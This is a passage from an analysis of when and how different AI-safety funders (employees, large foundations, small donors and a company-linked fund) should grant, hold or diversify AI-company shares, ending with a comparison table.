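*A staff member* often can't sell or grant most shares before spring. The company's match is a reason to donate up to the cap. It multiplies the value of a gift whether the account later holds or sells the shares, so it doesn't change how the strategies rank as long as the staff member still qualifies. Even after donating, their salary and future stock awards depend on the company, so keeping the donated shares is harder to justify.

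*A large foundation* has the best reason not to grant everything now, because its last dollar does less good than its first. If its last dollar does only 0.6 units of good, holding and diversifying both beat granting it now, even when v is 0.5. Carol N reports that in MacAskill's draft a large donor grants perhaps 5% of its present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while she favors 30–50%. Their estimates of how much money today's projects can absorb also differ widely. MacAskill sees opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Carol N replies that the 2026 US election alone cost $20 billion.

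They agree, though, that grants that make later giving more effective look especially good. In this case, such grants raise v, so giving some money now increases the value of the money a foundation keeps. Good Ventures seems to be acting on this view in global health, where Reid says it is speeding up its giving partly to create projects that future donors can expand. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their fortune.

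*A small independent donor* barely changes the field's budget, so the simple comparison fits best and a mixture matters least. *When to diversify?* agrees that small donors should accept more investment risk, but not vastly more, partly because many of them may reason the same way and hold the same shares. MacAskill and Davidson also think the argument for waiting is much weaker for small donors. If v is below 0.69, a small donor should grant the money.

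*A company-linked fund* may stand to gain more from the boom than its current shares suggest. At $300 a share, Anthropic would have passed at least three 50% rises, each of which lets its board add 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund. The fund could then own 11% of the company, up from 5%, and have about 5.5 times as much money as it has at $120. In a disappointment, it would have a fifth as much as it has at $120. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has announced no timetable for the fund's distributions, so outsiders can't tell how much the fund plans to grant before either outcome.

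| Funder | Hedging favors | Volatility and other donors' wealth favor | Timing favors | Belief that would change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Keeping a small holding, preferably in several AI companies | Selling most of the company's shares once free to do so | Donating up to the match, then granting early | The company will beat the market by about 30 points a year |
| Large foundation | A modest holding in a basket of AI shares | A diversified portfolio, with bonds to cover promised grants | Granting more now, especially to build organizations | AI workers will make money far more useful in a boom |
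| Small independent donor | Holding AI shares only if v is high | Owning what other safety donors don't | Granting nearly everything now | The donor's favorite projects will still lack money in a boom |
| Company-linked fund | No more of the company's shares, since a boom may bring extra ones | Selling steadily into other assets | Starting grants now and publishing a schedule | The company's success makes AI more dangerous, so need rises with its share price |
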